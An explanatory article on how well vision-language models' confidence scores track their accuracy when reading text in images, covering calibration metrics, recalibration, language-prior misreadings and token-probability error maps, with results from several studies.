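# Confidence calibration of vision-language models reading text in images, and why users cannot see the error rate

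## What calibration means when a model reads text

Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence in its outputs and the share of those outputs that are correct. If a system gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 readings and 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 600 are right, it is overconfident.

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and generate text. People now use them for optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable text, for example to transcribe an archive page or copy the total from an invoice. Calibration matters here because VLMs usually read text correctly, but their errors tend to look like correct readings, so users need some other sign of error. A confidence signal is a number or wording that provides this sign.

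### From image to text

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model, or decoder, writes the output. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a small model of this kind, with one billion parameters, a two-layer network as its projector, and a decoder that started out as the text-only model Qwen3.

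The decoder writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word fragment or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and everything it has already written. The probabilities therefore depend on both the marks in the image and how likely each token is to follow the preceding text. In the simplest setting, the decoder then picks the most probable token. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on illegible text, lists this setting as greedy decoding.

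People ask models to read text in different ways. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, define OCR proper as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the visible text within an agreed scope and a person should be able to verify every element against the image. They treat answering questions about text and extracting values as downstream tasks. Answering a question about a scene, such as "when does this shop close?", requires one string from a photograph that may contain many. Field extraction means reading named values from a document, such as the invoice number or the total.

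What counts as an error depends on whether the model is transcribing text or extracting a field. A transcription can be 99% right, but a field is either right or wrong. A field can be wrong even if the model copies every character correctly, for example when it enters the subtotal as the total. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) distinguishes the printed string "1.250,00 EUR" from the amount it represents and from its role as a debit or a credit. A system can get any one of these wrong and the others right.

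### Error rates

The standard measure for transcription is the character error rate (CER), which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of character substitutions, deletions and insertions in the smallest set of edits that turns the true text into the model's output, and N is the length of the true text. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) points out that the value can exceed 1 when a model inserts a lot of text that isn't in the image. *GutenOCR* (2026) avoids this by dividing by the length of the longer text, so its figures are not quite comparable with those of other papers.

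Scores on clean benchmarks are now high. In October 2026, the eight document-reading systems that Li and colleagues selected from the OmniDocBench leaderboard had text scores between 95.60 and 97.35 out of 100, or an edit distance of about 3 to 4%.

Even at a character error rate (CER) of 1%, a page of 2,000 characters has about 20 wrong ones. The CER is the same whether they all fall in one garbled line or each spoils a different name. It also doesn't account for how serious each error is. In one of Lonkar's examples, an amount of 1,250.00 comes out as 12,500.00. This mistake counts as three edits, which add 0.15 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page, but it multiplies the amount by ten.

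Computing a CER requires having the correct text already. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen ways of extracting text from Spanish scholarship on the Visigoths, and to do this they transcribed about 15 pages of each document by hand. The best method had a CER of 1.3%. That figure describes the pages they transcribed and perhaps others like them. A historian with a new page cannot use it to tell whether a king's name has been misread, as in the paper's opening example, where "Liuva II" became "Liuva 11". The researchers call such errors invisible to non-expert users.

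An error rate describes a set of outputs. A user has only one output and no correct text to compare it with, since anyone who had the correct text would not need the model. Confidence signals are an attempt to solve this problem by giving each output its own number.

### Measuring a confidence signal

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p:

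P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p

With finitely many outputs nobody can check this at every p. The usual substitute is to sort the outputs into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated system lies along its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

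ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of outputs in it, n is the total number of outputs, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The best possible score is zero. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used ten in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, their study of VLMs on general image, video and mathematics questions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that too few bins hide miscalibration and too many exaggerate it.

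ECE also treats a five-point gap at 55% confidence the same as one at 95%. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) stress this objection in *Beyond ECE*. At 95% confidence, a five-point shortfall in accuracy means that errors are twice as common as the score implies.

The Brier score takes no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

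Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards calibration, accuracy, and the separation of right outputs from wrong ones, so a single value is hard to interpret. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a model that always reports the same confidence q has a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q) at accuracy a. With q at 0.9, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.17 and one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.05, although neither model's confidence signal carries any information.

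AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the correct output and c⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every correct output ranks above every error, and 0.5 is guessing.

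Two further quantities apply when someone accepts outputs above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Neither means much alone, because a system can reach almost any selective risk by accepting very few outputs.

### A thousand fields

Suppose a VLM extracts 1,000 fields from a stack of invoices, gives each field a confidence of 95%, and gets 950 of them right.

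If a system reads 1,000 fields, gets 50 wrong, and gives every field a confidence of 0.95, all the outputs fall into one bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.95, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 and the system is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard. But the errors have the same score as the correct fields, so AUROC is 0.5. A reviewer with time to check 100 fields can only pick them at random and will find about five errors, leaving about 45 among the other 900. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe the general case, a flat profile in which every confidence equals the overall accuracy and ECE is 0 under any choice of bins.

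Suppose the same 1,000 readings, with the same 50 mistakes, had different scores. The model gives 900 fields a score of 99%, and 891 of them are right and 9 wrong. It gives the other 100 a score of 59%, and 59 of them are right and 41 wrong. Each group's score matches its accuracy, so the ECE is still 0, but AUROC rises to 0.88. The reviewer checks the 100 low-scoring fields and finds 41 errors, leaving 9 in the 900 unchecked fields. Finding 41 errors by checking fields at random would have taken about 820 checks.

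A third set of scores keeps the same two groups but gives the upper group 99.9% and the lower group 89%. These scores are overconfident, badly so for the doubtful fields, and ECE rises to 0.038. The reviewer loses nothing, because the same 100 fields are still at the bottom of the list.

| Confidence given to the fields | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 100 checks | Error rate in the other 900 |
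|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 | about 5 | 5% |
| 99% for 900, 59% for 100 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.88 | 41 | 1% |
| 99.9% for 900, 89% for 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.88 | 41 | 1% |

In the last two columns, coverage stays at 90% while selective risk falls from 5% to 1%. The best possible result would come from a perfect ordering, where 50 checks would find all 50 errors and the other 950 fields would contain none. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as a benchmark. Under it, a system with accuracy *a* could in principle accept any share of its outputs up to *a* without an error.

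Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to trust one field scored at 95% needs calibration, meaning that about 95% of fields with that score are read correctly. Someone looking for the errors in a batch needs misread fields to score lower than correct ones. A flat score, which is the same for every field, can't help with that search even though it matches the average accuracy.

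Real signals show the same split, though much of the evidence comes from tasks other than reading. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals on text-only questions. Their ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model put into words, resolution being the part of the Brier score that reflects how far accuracy differs between high and low scores. (The pooled ECEs come from partly different sets of questions, so the match is looser than it looks.)

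Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested a small VLM on photographs of food and compared two confidence signals: the confidence the model stated and the average probability of its answer tokens. ECE was low for both in most conditions, roughly 0.02 to 0.12. Under strong motion blur, AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for token probability. Only about seven of the 100 answers in that condition were wrong, so the exact values are unreliable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise.

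*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) compared signals for deciding which of a model's readings to accept, while keeping coverage, the share of readings accepted, nearly constant. On IIIT5K, a set of cropped word images, filtering by one model's token probabilities accepted 90.0% of readings, and the paper's measure of tail errors was 19.6%. Filtering by a signal from controlled geometric changes to the image accepted 89.5%, with tail errors at 0.3%.

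### Recalibration

Miscalibrated confidence scores are often easy to correct. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and passes its scores through a function that adjusts them to match observed accuracy. To fit the function, someone has to mark a held-out set of outputs as right or wrong, and those outputs should resemble the ones the model will produce in use.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, q = σ(a·z + b), choosing a and b to make the marked outcomes as probable as possible. Here z is the original score on the log-odds scale, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a logistic shape.

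Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for all the candidate answers, the logits, by a single parameter T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the predicted answer does too. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. The method became popular after Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of one image classifier on photographs of objects from 16.5% to 1.3%.

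Platt scaling with a = 0.88 and b = −1.47 changes the 99.9% scores in the third set above to 99% and the 89% scores to 59%, which lowers the ECE to 0. AUROC stays at 0.88, and the reviewer's list does not change. If the model had instead given every field 99%, recalibration would lower every score to 95% and the ECE from 0.04 to 0, but the 50 errors would be as hard to find as before.

This holds for any strictly increasing rescaling, because such a rescaling keeps the outputs in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. Rabanser and Papernot stress that the same is true of the set of outputs that pass at a given coverage.

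Two common calibration methods can slightly change how outputs are ranked. Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same value, creating ties. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of all the candidate answers, so one output's top probability can overtake another's. In a toy example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), two images start at 0.45 and 0.40 and end, at a temperature of 0.3, at 0.59 and 0.77. In practice the effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the ECE of their image classifiers but left the distance from the ideal ordering largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for language models on text. The fitted temperatures, mostly between 5 and 10, lowered all confidence towards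 the average accuracy and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Improving the ranking requires new information about the individual output.

Recalibration also holds only for the unit it was fitted on. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish the calibration of a language model's next token from that of its whole answer, and Lonkar makes the same point about documents. If each token independently has a 99% chance of being right, a ten-token field has about a 90% chance of being right, and an invoice with twenty such fields has about a 13% chance of having no errors.

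## Why a misreading looks like a correct reading

A VLM's decoder has a language prior, a learned expectation of which words usually follow which, independent of the image. When the marks on a page are ambiguous, the prior favours an ordinary word that makes a grammatical sentence, so any resulting error reads like correct text.

### How the prior changes a word

The probability that the decoder gives to a token doesn't show how much of it came from the image and how much from the preceding words. Bayes' rule separates the two for an ideal reader:

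P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) · P(text)

The first factor measures how well the marks fit a candidate reading, and the second is the language prior. A VLM doesn't calculate them separately, but the rule is useful for understanding how one can outweigh the other.

A 317-page Canadian inquiry report contains the typo "enable theme to provide". The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine tools on this report, and several, including Google's Gemini, wrote "them". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marks fit "theme" 50 times better than "them", but that "them" is 1,000 times as likely as "theme" after "enable". The odds are then 20 to 1 for "them", so greedy decoding writes it. If a sharper image favoured "theme" by 100,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 for "theme".

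Once the decoder has written "them", it predicts later tokens partly from that word, so the rest of the sentence fits the error. The finished line shows only the word the decoder chose and omits the other candidates.

The prior can prevail because the visual evidence is weak or because the text itself is odd. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a study from Amazon, distinguish filling a gap that the model cannot see from overriding evidence that it can see. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) deals with gaps, using documents with degraded characters. An unfamiliar script has a similar effect, since the marks may be sharp but the model cannot identify them. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), which covers many such scripts, 68.4% of outputs on average were in the wrong script and only 6.0% were empty. (Training that rewards guessing probably contributes to this.)

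Models misread odd text even when it is perfectly legible. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Liu, Shu and colleagues changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa" in photographs of signs, and models still answered with the usual words. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on rendered pages. DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens, read "ayreadl" as "already" and "Squeaker" as "Square".

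Bayes' rule suggests that a model with less visual information should depend more on the prior, and Liang and colleagues' results fit this. When they replaced all the words on their pages with random strings of letters, DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% to 20% with the fewest visual tokens and from 98% to 62% with the most they tested. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional engine, lost only 4.9 points and stayed near 90%.

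Models may also rely less on the image as the text they generate gets longer. Yao, Liao and colleagues report this in *PAR*, and they also report that models tend to recite familiar passages from memory.

### Garbled strings and real words

Traditional engines such as Tesseract and Kraken also use neural networks, but they have no decoder that generates text token by token. Their typical mistake is to confuse characters with similar shapes. In the DAISY Consortium's test, the traditional engine ABBYY FineReader turned "français" into "franpais", which anyone who knows French will notice. Mistral's OCR service, which uses a language model, turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese".

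*A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021) gives the usual terms for two kinds of misreading. Reading "word" as "wcnd" is a non-word error, which a dictionary can catch. Reading it as "work" is a real-word error, which a reader can notice only from context, if at all.

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, measured how often letter errors turn a word into another real word. They estimated the chance rate by corrupting the same words at random. In printed German, 30% of letter errors by general-purpose VLMs produced another real word, against 3% by chance. For traditional OCR engines, the share was 4%, against 5% by chance. In printed Vietnamese, where many short strings are words, the share was 87% for VLMs and 25% for traditional engines.

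English print is an exception. In it, 14% of the VLMs' letter errors formed real words, compared with 18% for traditional engines, although the VLM figure was still well above its chance rate of 5%. A spelling check would therefore catch most letter errors by either type of system in English print, but very few of a VLM's letter errors in Vietnamese.

Some errors escape even an attentive reader. Two of Nguyen and Zang's examples each get one letter wrong. A reader easily corrects "strategicallv", but can't tell from the surrounding sentence that "ACFD" should be "AGFD", an agency's acronym. Misread names, codes and amounts are hard to notice for the same reason.

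### Pages with altered words

Lee and colleagues tested legible but odd text on a larger scale. They took 1,455 passages from web pages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and rendered every passage as a clean page image. The altered text was the correct answer, so restoring the original word counted as an error.

They altered the text in three ways. Scrambling shuffled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Visual substitution replaced some letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaced every letter ("xkpmewqi"). They did not scramble Chinese text, which has no spaces between words.

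The main measure was the word error rate (WER), which counts edits to words instead of characters. In English, the alterations raised the WER of the traditional engines Tesseract and docTR by at most 0.7 percentage points. The increase was 0.1 to 3.4 points for five VLMs specialized in OCR, and 0.6 to 6.9 points for seven of the eight general-purpose VLMs. For the eighth, Gemini-3-Flash, it was at most 0.23 points, so a VLM can copy altered text about as faithfully as a traditional engine.

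Results on unaltered pages did not predict these differences. On unaltered English pages, Qwen3.5-4B had a word error rate (WER) of 0.22%, slightly better than Tesseract's 0.31%. Scrambling raised the WER by 2.29 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.17 points for Tesseract.

The pattern is less consistent in the other languages. In Chinese, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B's results barely changed. In Korean, Tesseract had a word error rate of 40% before any alteration, so its resistance to the language prior would help users little.

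Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on scrambled English words. Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27% of its errors, and olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR-specialized VLM, in 59%. The models copied most scrambled words correctly, however. olmOCR-2-7B got about 5% of them wrong, so it restored roughly 3% of all the scrambled words.

Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambling raised the error rate on these words from 0.40% to 2.93%. An average English page had about 600 words, 44 of them scrambled, so this amounts to about 14 extra errors in the unaltered words and fewer than two errors in the scrambled ones. Lee and colleagues suspect a common mechanism, since errors on unaltered words tended to increase more in models that restored more words. Someone who checked only the odd words on a page would therefore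 miss most of the additional errors.

In a test of the mechanism, Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word on each of 500 English pages. It restored the original spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters. It restored none of the random strings, which resemble no word that its prior could supply. The model restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

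The model had detected the change, since its attention to the highlighted word rose in the early and late layers when the letters were scrambled. Of the 20 scrambled words that it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose internal representations changed least at the last layer. Some other wrong answers came from elsewhere on the page. On a page listing audiobooks about the keto diet, for instance, the model read an altered form of "health" as "keto".

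Instructing Qwen3-VL-4B to copy errors exactly cut the effect of scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points but raised the word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Rendered pages with deliberate typos are artificial, so Lee and colleagues also used 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. When five VLMs extracted the codes directly from the page images, their median F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false codes, was 69%. Pipelines that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93%. Claude is much larger than the five VLMs, which may explain part of the gap.

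### Greek and Arabic editions

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five VLMs with two conventional OCR engines, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. On scans of real books, the median CERs of the VLMs and the OCR engines overlapped. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, did best in Arabic and tied with LightOnOCR-1B in Greek. Tesseract, which had not, did worse than most of the VLMs.

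They then rendered new pages with altered text. Changing the word order had little effect, adding at most 1.65 points to any VLM's median CER. In the harshest test of spelling, they shuffled the letters of each sentence across its words. The table gives the CER on real scans and the increase caused by this shuffling on rendered pages.

| System | Type | Greek: median CER | Greek: increase (points) | Arabic: median CER | Arabic: increase (points) |
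|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional | 4.1% | 2.8 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 7.5% | 6.1 | 24.6% | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | VLM | 4.1% | 12.6 | 15.4% | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | VLM | 6.7% | 12.6 | 20.8% | 23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | VLM | 6.4% | 17.1 | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 8.0% | 42.5 | 17.6% | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLM | 5.1% | 16.9 | 11.3% | 10.6 |

Shuffling letters raised the VLMs' character error rate by 10.6 to 42.5 points and that of the traditional recognizers by 2.5 to 6.1. In both languages, every VLM's increase was larger than every traditional recognizer's, even though the two groups' error rates overlap on real scans. Since word order mattered so little, the effect seems to depend on familiar words and spellings more than on syntax.

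The errors on real scans differed in a similar way. In Arabic, 45% of the VLMs' misread words were real words, compared with 34% for Tesseract and 22% for Kraken. The Greek figures were closer, at 27%, 21% and 17%.

Karamolegkou and colleagues are cautious about the cause. A VLM's character error rate would rise if the model changed nonsense into plausible words, but also if it were less accurate on unfamiliar letter sequences. Counting errors can't show which explanation is right.

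### Measuring the contribution of the image

To separate them, the same study measured image gain. Karamolegkou and colleagues took each token that a model had written and calculated its probability twice, once with the image and once without:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

In both calculations, the model also receives the text it wrote before that token. A gain of zero means the image did not change the token's probability. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1 means the image made the token about 2.7 times as likely.

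If the language prior alone produced a wrong word, removing the image should hardly change that word's probability, so its gain should be near zero. A misreading of the marks should have a higher gain. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore compared wrong whole words with small visual confusions, such as a wrong accent on the right letter.

In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B fitted the language-prior explanation. The median gain was 0.17 for its wrong words and 1.40 for its visual confusions, so the image made the wrong words only about 1.2 times as likely. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse. Its wrong words depended heavily on the image, with a median gain of 1.97, compared with 1.30 for its visual confusions. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the gains for wrong words and visual confusions did not differ significantly in comparisons within the same page.

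In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than visual confusions in all three models, but the gain was still between 1.5 and 3.5, so the image contributed a good deal to these errors too.

A fluent error therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, because the model may have misread the marks and then written the nearest real word. Low gain doesn't prove it either. Once a model has written the start of a long word, it can often predict the remaining tokens without the image, whether or not the first token came from the image.

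Giving the image more weight does not help in every language, which also suggests that neglect of the image is not the general cause of the errors. M3ID, a method that amplifies the difference between predictions with and without the image, reduced the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but increased it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

### Where the prior helps, and what a low error rate conceals

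The language prior is usually right on ordinary text. If a stain covers two letters of a common word, the most likely word is probably the printed one, while a recognizer that uses only the visible marks will leave a gap or output a garbled string. The prior fails on the typo "theme" because that typo is rare.

VLMs can be very accurate, partly for this reason. The DAISY Consortium found four genuine deviations by Gemini in about 70,000 words of the inquiry report. Explicitly instructing it to copy verbatim reduced this to between zero and two per run. Gemini also correctly read "COVID" from the page image where the PDF's stored text had "COvID".

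Damaged archives show both the benefit and the danger of reading text with VLMs. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared VLMs with traditional engines on 175 mostly typewritten pages from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985), using noisy black-and-white scans from microfilm. Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose VLM, had the lowest median character error rate (CER) at 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional engine, and 11.86% for Tesseract.

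Qwen 3.6 has a higher mean CER than docTR, however (11.17% against 10.23%). It transcribed most pages very well but failed badly on a few. Gardella and colleagues describe some VLM outputs that omit large parts of a page or repeat text endlessly. These failures raise the CER sharply, and a user who compares the output with the page can usually see them.

Other errors hardly affect the CER. Gardella and colleagues use the term hallucination for plausible text that has no visual support or contradicts the image. They found that VLMs added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. In other documents, models replaced one person or country with another, again mostly in legible passages. The substitutes tend to be spelled like the originals, so each adds only a few character edits. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, a false name is a serious error despite its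 small effect on the CER.

Where a region had no readable text at all, most of the VLMs produced plausible words, although the instructions for promptable models told them to write "[ilegible]". Different models produced different words for the same region, which suggests that the words came from their language priors. (It is also one reason to compare the outputs of different systems.)

The study describes examples of errors but does not count how often each kind occurs. It shows that invented names can occur even when the CER is low, but not how many of the 175 pages contain one.

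### What fluency and averages reveal about one page

Fluent text is weak evidence that a VLM read an image correctly, because many of its errors are fluent too. Text that isn't fluent is more informative but still ambiguous, since a strange spelling may be a misreading or a faithful copy of a mistake on the page.

A preserved misspelling doesn't show that the model copied the surrounding words accurately. In the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". A historian who saw the second word might wrongly conclude that the model copies spelling exactly.

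A benchmark median of 1.72% doesn't show whether a new page falls in the better or worse half, or how the errors are spread across its lines. In the Greek test, Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B both had a median CER of 4.1%, but Kraken transcribed 53% of the lines without error and LightOnOCR-1B only 27%.

The token probabilities a VLM computes as it writes might help distinguish misread lines from correct ones. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether these probabilities are lower where the model has invented or replaced a word.

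## Token probabilities as a measure of error

The probability that a VLM gives each token it writes is the confidence signal that needs the least extra computation, because the model already calculates it. If invented names and misread digits had lower probabilities than correct text, a program could mark them as the model wrote them. Experiments suggest that this works for only some errors. Many users can't try it because the products they use don't return the probabilities.

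### From one token to a page

The softmax function turns the decoder's raw scores, the logits z, into a probability for each token t:

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Software usually returns the natural logarithm of this number, called the log-probability or logprob. A value of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google tutorial, Dong (2025) gives a text-only example in which a model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.4%). Dong suggests sending a label to a person if the top two probabilities are close, or if the chosen label's probability is below a threshold such as 90%.

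A word, an invoice field or a page usually has more than one token, so someone has to decide how to combine the probabilities. The mean is the simplest choice. The product has a more exact meaning. Since each token's probability already depends on the tokens before it, multiplying them gives the model's probability for the whole string:

p(t₁ … tₙ | image) = Πᵢ p(tᵢ | image, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.999, the product is about 0.61 for a page of 500 tokens and 0.37 for 1,000, while the mean stays at 0.999. A fixed threshold on the product would therefore reject long pages for their length alone. The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few low-probability tokens barely lower it on a long page.

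| Output | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of 500 tokens, all at 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| The same page with one token at 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Page of 500 tokens, all at 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.37 |
| Field of six tokens, five at 0.999 and one at 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The second page contains a digit with a 50% chance of being wrong, and the third contains nothing unusual, yet their mean token probabilities agree to three decimal places. In the six-token field, the same doubtful digit lowers the mean by 0.083. So a mean that is useful for an invoice total can be nearly useless for a page.

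The minimum token probability is low when the model is unsure of even one digit, however long the text is. But it also tends to fall as the text gets longer. A long page nearly always has some token with a low probability, often because the model could have formatted a heading or a line break in two ways.

Another option is to use only the first token of a field. The later tokens of a long word are often easy to predict, so their high probabilities can hide uncertainty about the choice of word. In the benchmark ConfBench, first-token scores worked best. But they don't capture uncertainty that arises later in the field, as when the model misreads the amount 1,250.00 as 1,280.00.

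These scores all use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives:

H = −Σₜ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, as when a mark could be a 5 or a 6, the entropy is 1 bit. If 50 other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits. The chosen token's probability is the same in both cases, although the model has narrowed the choice to two candidates in the first and has barely narrowed the alternatives in the second.

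### What a high score means

Token probability measures the model's confidence in the next token, given the image and the text so far, not whether that token matches the page.

The typo "enable theme to provide" illustrates the difference. With the invented odds used earlier, 20 to 1 in favour of "them", the model would give its misreading a probability of about 95%. If a better scan made the marks fit "theme" 2,000 times better than "them", the odds would be 2 to 1 for "theme", and the model would copy the typo correctly but with a probability of only 67%. A reviewer who started with the lowest probabilities would check the correct transcription before the misreading.

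The tokens that follow a misreading don't necessarily reveal it, because they tend to fit the wrong word and can have high probabilities. A skipped line has no tokens and so no probabilities, although the token at which the model jumped ahead might have a low one.

Image gain compares a token's probability with and without the image. This gives some idea of where the model's certainty came from, but it requires a second calculation.

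### Word recognizers in 2022

Text recognition models were overconfident before VLMs existed. In *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models*, Slossberg, Anschel and colleagues (2022) tested dedicated recognizers that read one word cropped from a photograph, such as a word on a shop sign. These recognizers output one character at a time, and the researchers scored each word by multiplying its character probabilities. In their opening example, a recognizer reads "COFFEE" as "COFEEE" with a score of 95.6%, which calibration lowers to 45.3%.

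Eight recognizers had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.98%, with individual values from 1.8% to 9.6%. Slossberg and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the character predictions, choosing the temperature that brought whole-word scores closest to the share of words read correctly. This reduced the average ECE to 1.75% and the worst recognizer's ECE from 9.6% to 1.4%.

Choosing the temperature to calibrate individual characters gave worse results. It still helped recognizers that predict each character without using earlier predictions, but in recognizers that feed each predicted character into the next step, as a VLM does with tokens, it left word scores worse calibrated than no adjustment.

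Calibrated probabilities for characters don't guarantee calibrated probabilities for words. Suppose a recognizer reads each character of a two-letter word correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads the whole word correctly 81% of the time, but if the two characters always fail together, it does so 90% of the time. Multiplying the character probabilities gives 81% in both cases, which is too low when the errors coincide.

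Calibrating on whole words can also fail if the fitting method scores a word as the sum of its characters' losses. Negative log-likelihood, the usual objective for temperature scaling, does this because a word's probability is the product of its character probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Temperature scaling with this objective left the average ECE almost unchanged, at 5.88%.

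Slossberg and colleagues also estimated the chance that a word is at most one edit away from the correct text. In another example, "COFEEE" scores 75% for an exact reading and 98% for at most one edit. The second score might be enough for building a search index, but not for paying an invoice.

The recognizers were much simpler than a VLM. The study also measured calibration without reporting AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the scores separated misread words from correct ones.

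### Maps of uncertain passages

A page score can't tell a proofreader where to look. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, therefore calculated the entropy of each token and averaged it over a window that moves along the text one token at a time:

Aᵢ = (1/W) · Σ Hⱼ, for j from i to i + W − 1

W is the number of tokens in the window. A program can colour the text by this average, so that uncertain passages stand out.

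Kaltchenko had GPT-4o transcribe 12 pages of research papers with many formulas, each at three resolutions, which gave 36 transcripts. For each transcript, the program highlighted the three ten-token windows with the highest average entropy. In a pilot, marking single tokens had scattered one error over several marks, and 20-token windows had merged unrelated errors. On pages of 200 to 600 tokens, three ten-token windows make up 5% to 15% of the text.

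OpenAI's interface returned only the most probable tokens at each step, so Kaltchenko treated all the rest as one token. This can only underestimate the entropy. In the example above with 50 alternatives at 0.01 each, using only the top five tokens would give 1.3 bits instead of the true 3.8. Kaltchenko requested more alternatives when the tokens not returned had a combined probability above 0.1.

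Three graduate students compared the transcripts with the originals, and the paper reports that the vast majority of the errors fell inside the highlighted windows. Typical errors were minus signs read as tildes, unmatched brackets, Greek letters read as Latin ones, and missing subscripts. Some windows contained no error, often where the model had low confidence about punctuation near a formula. The rule marks three windows even on a perfect page, so false alarms are unavoidable.

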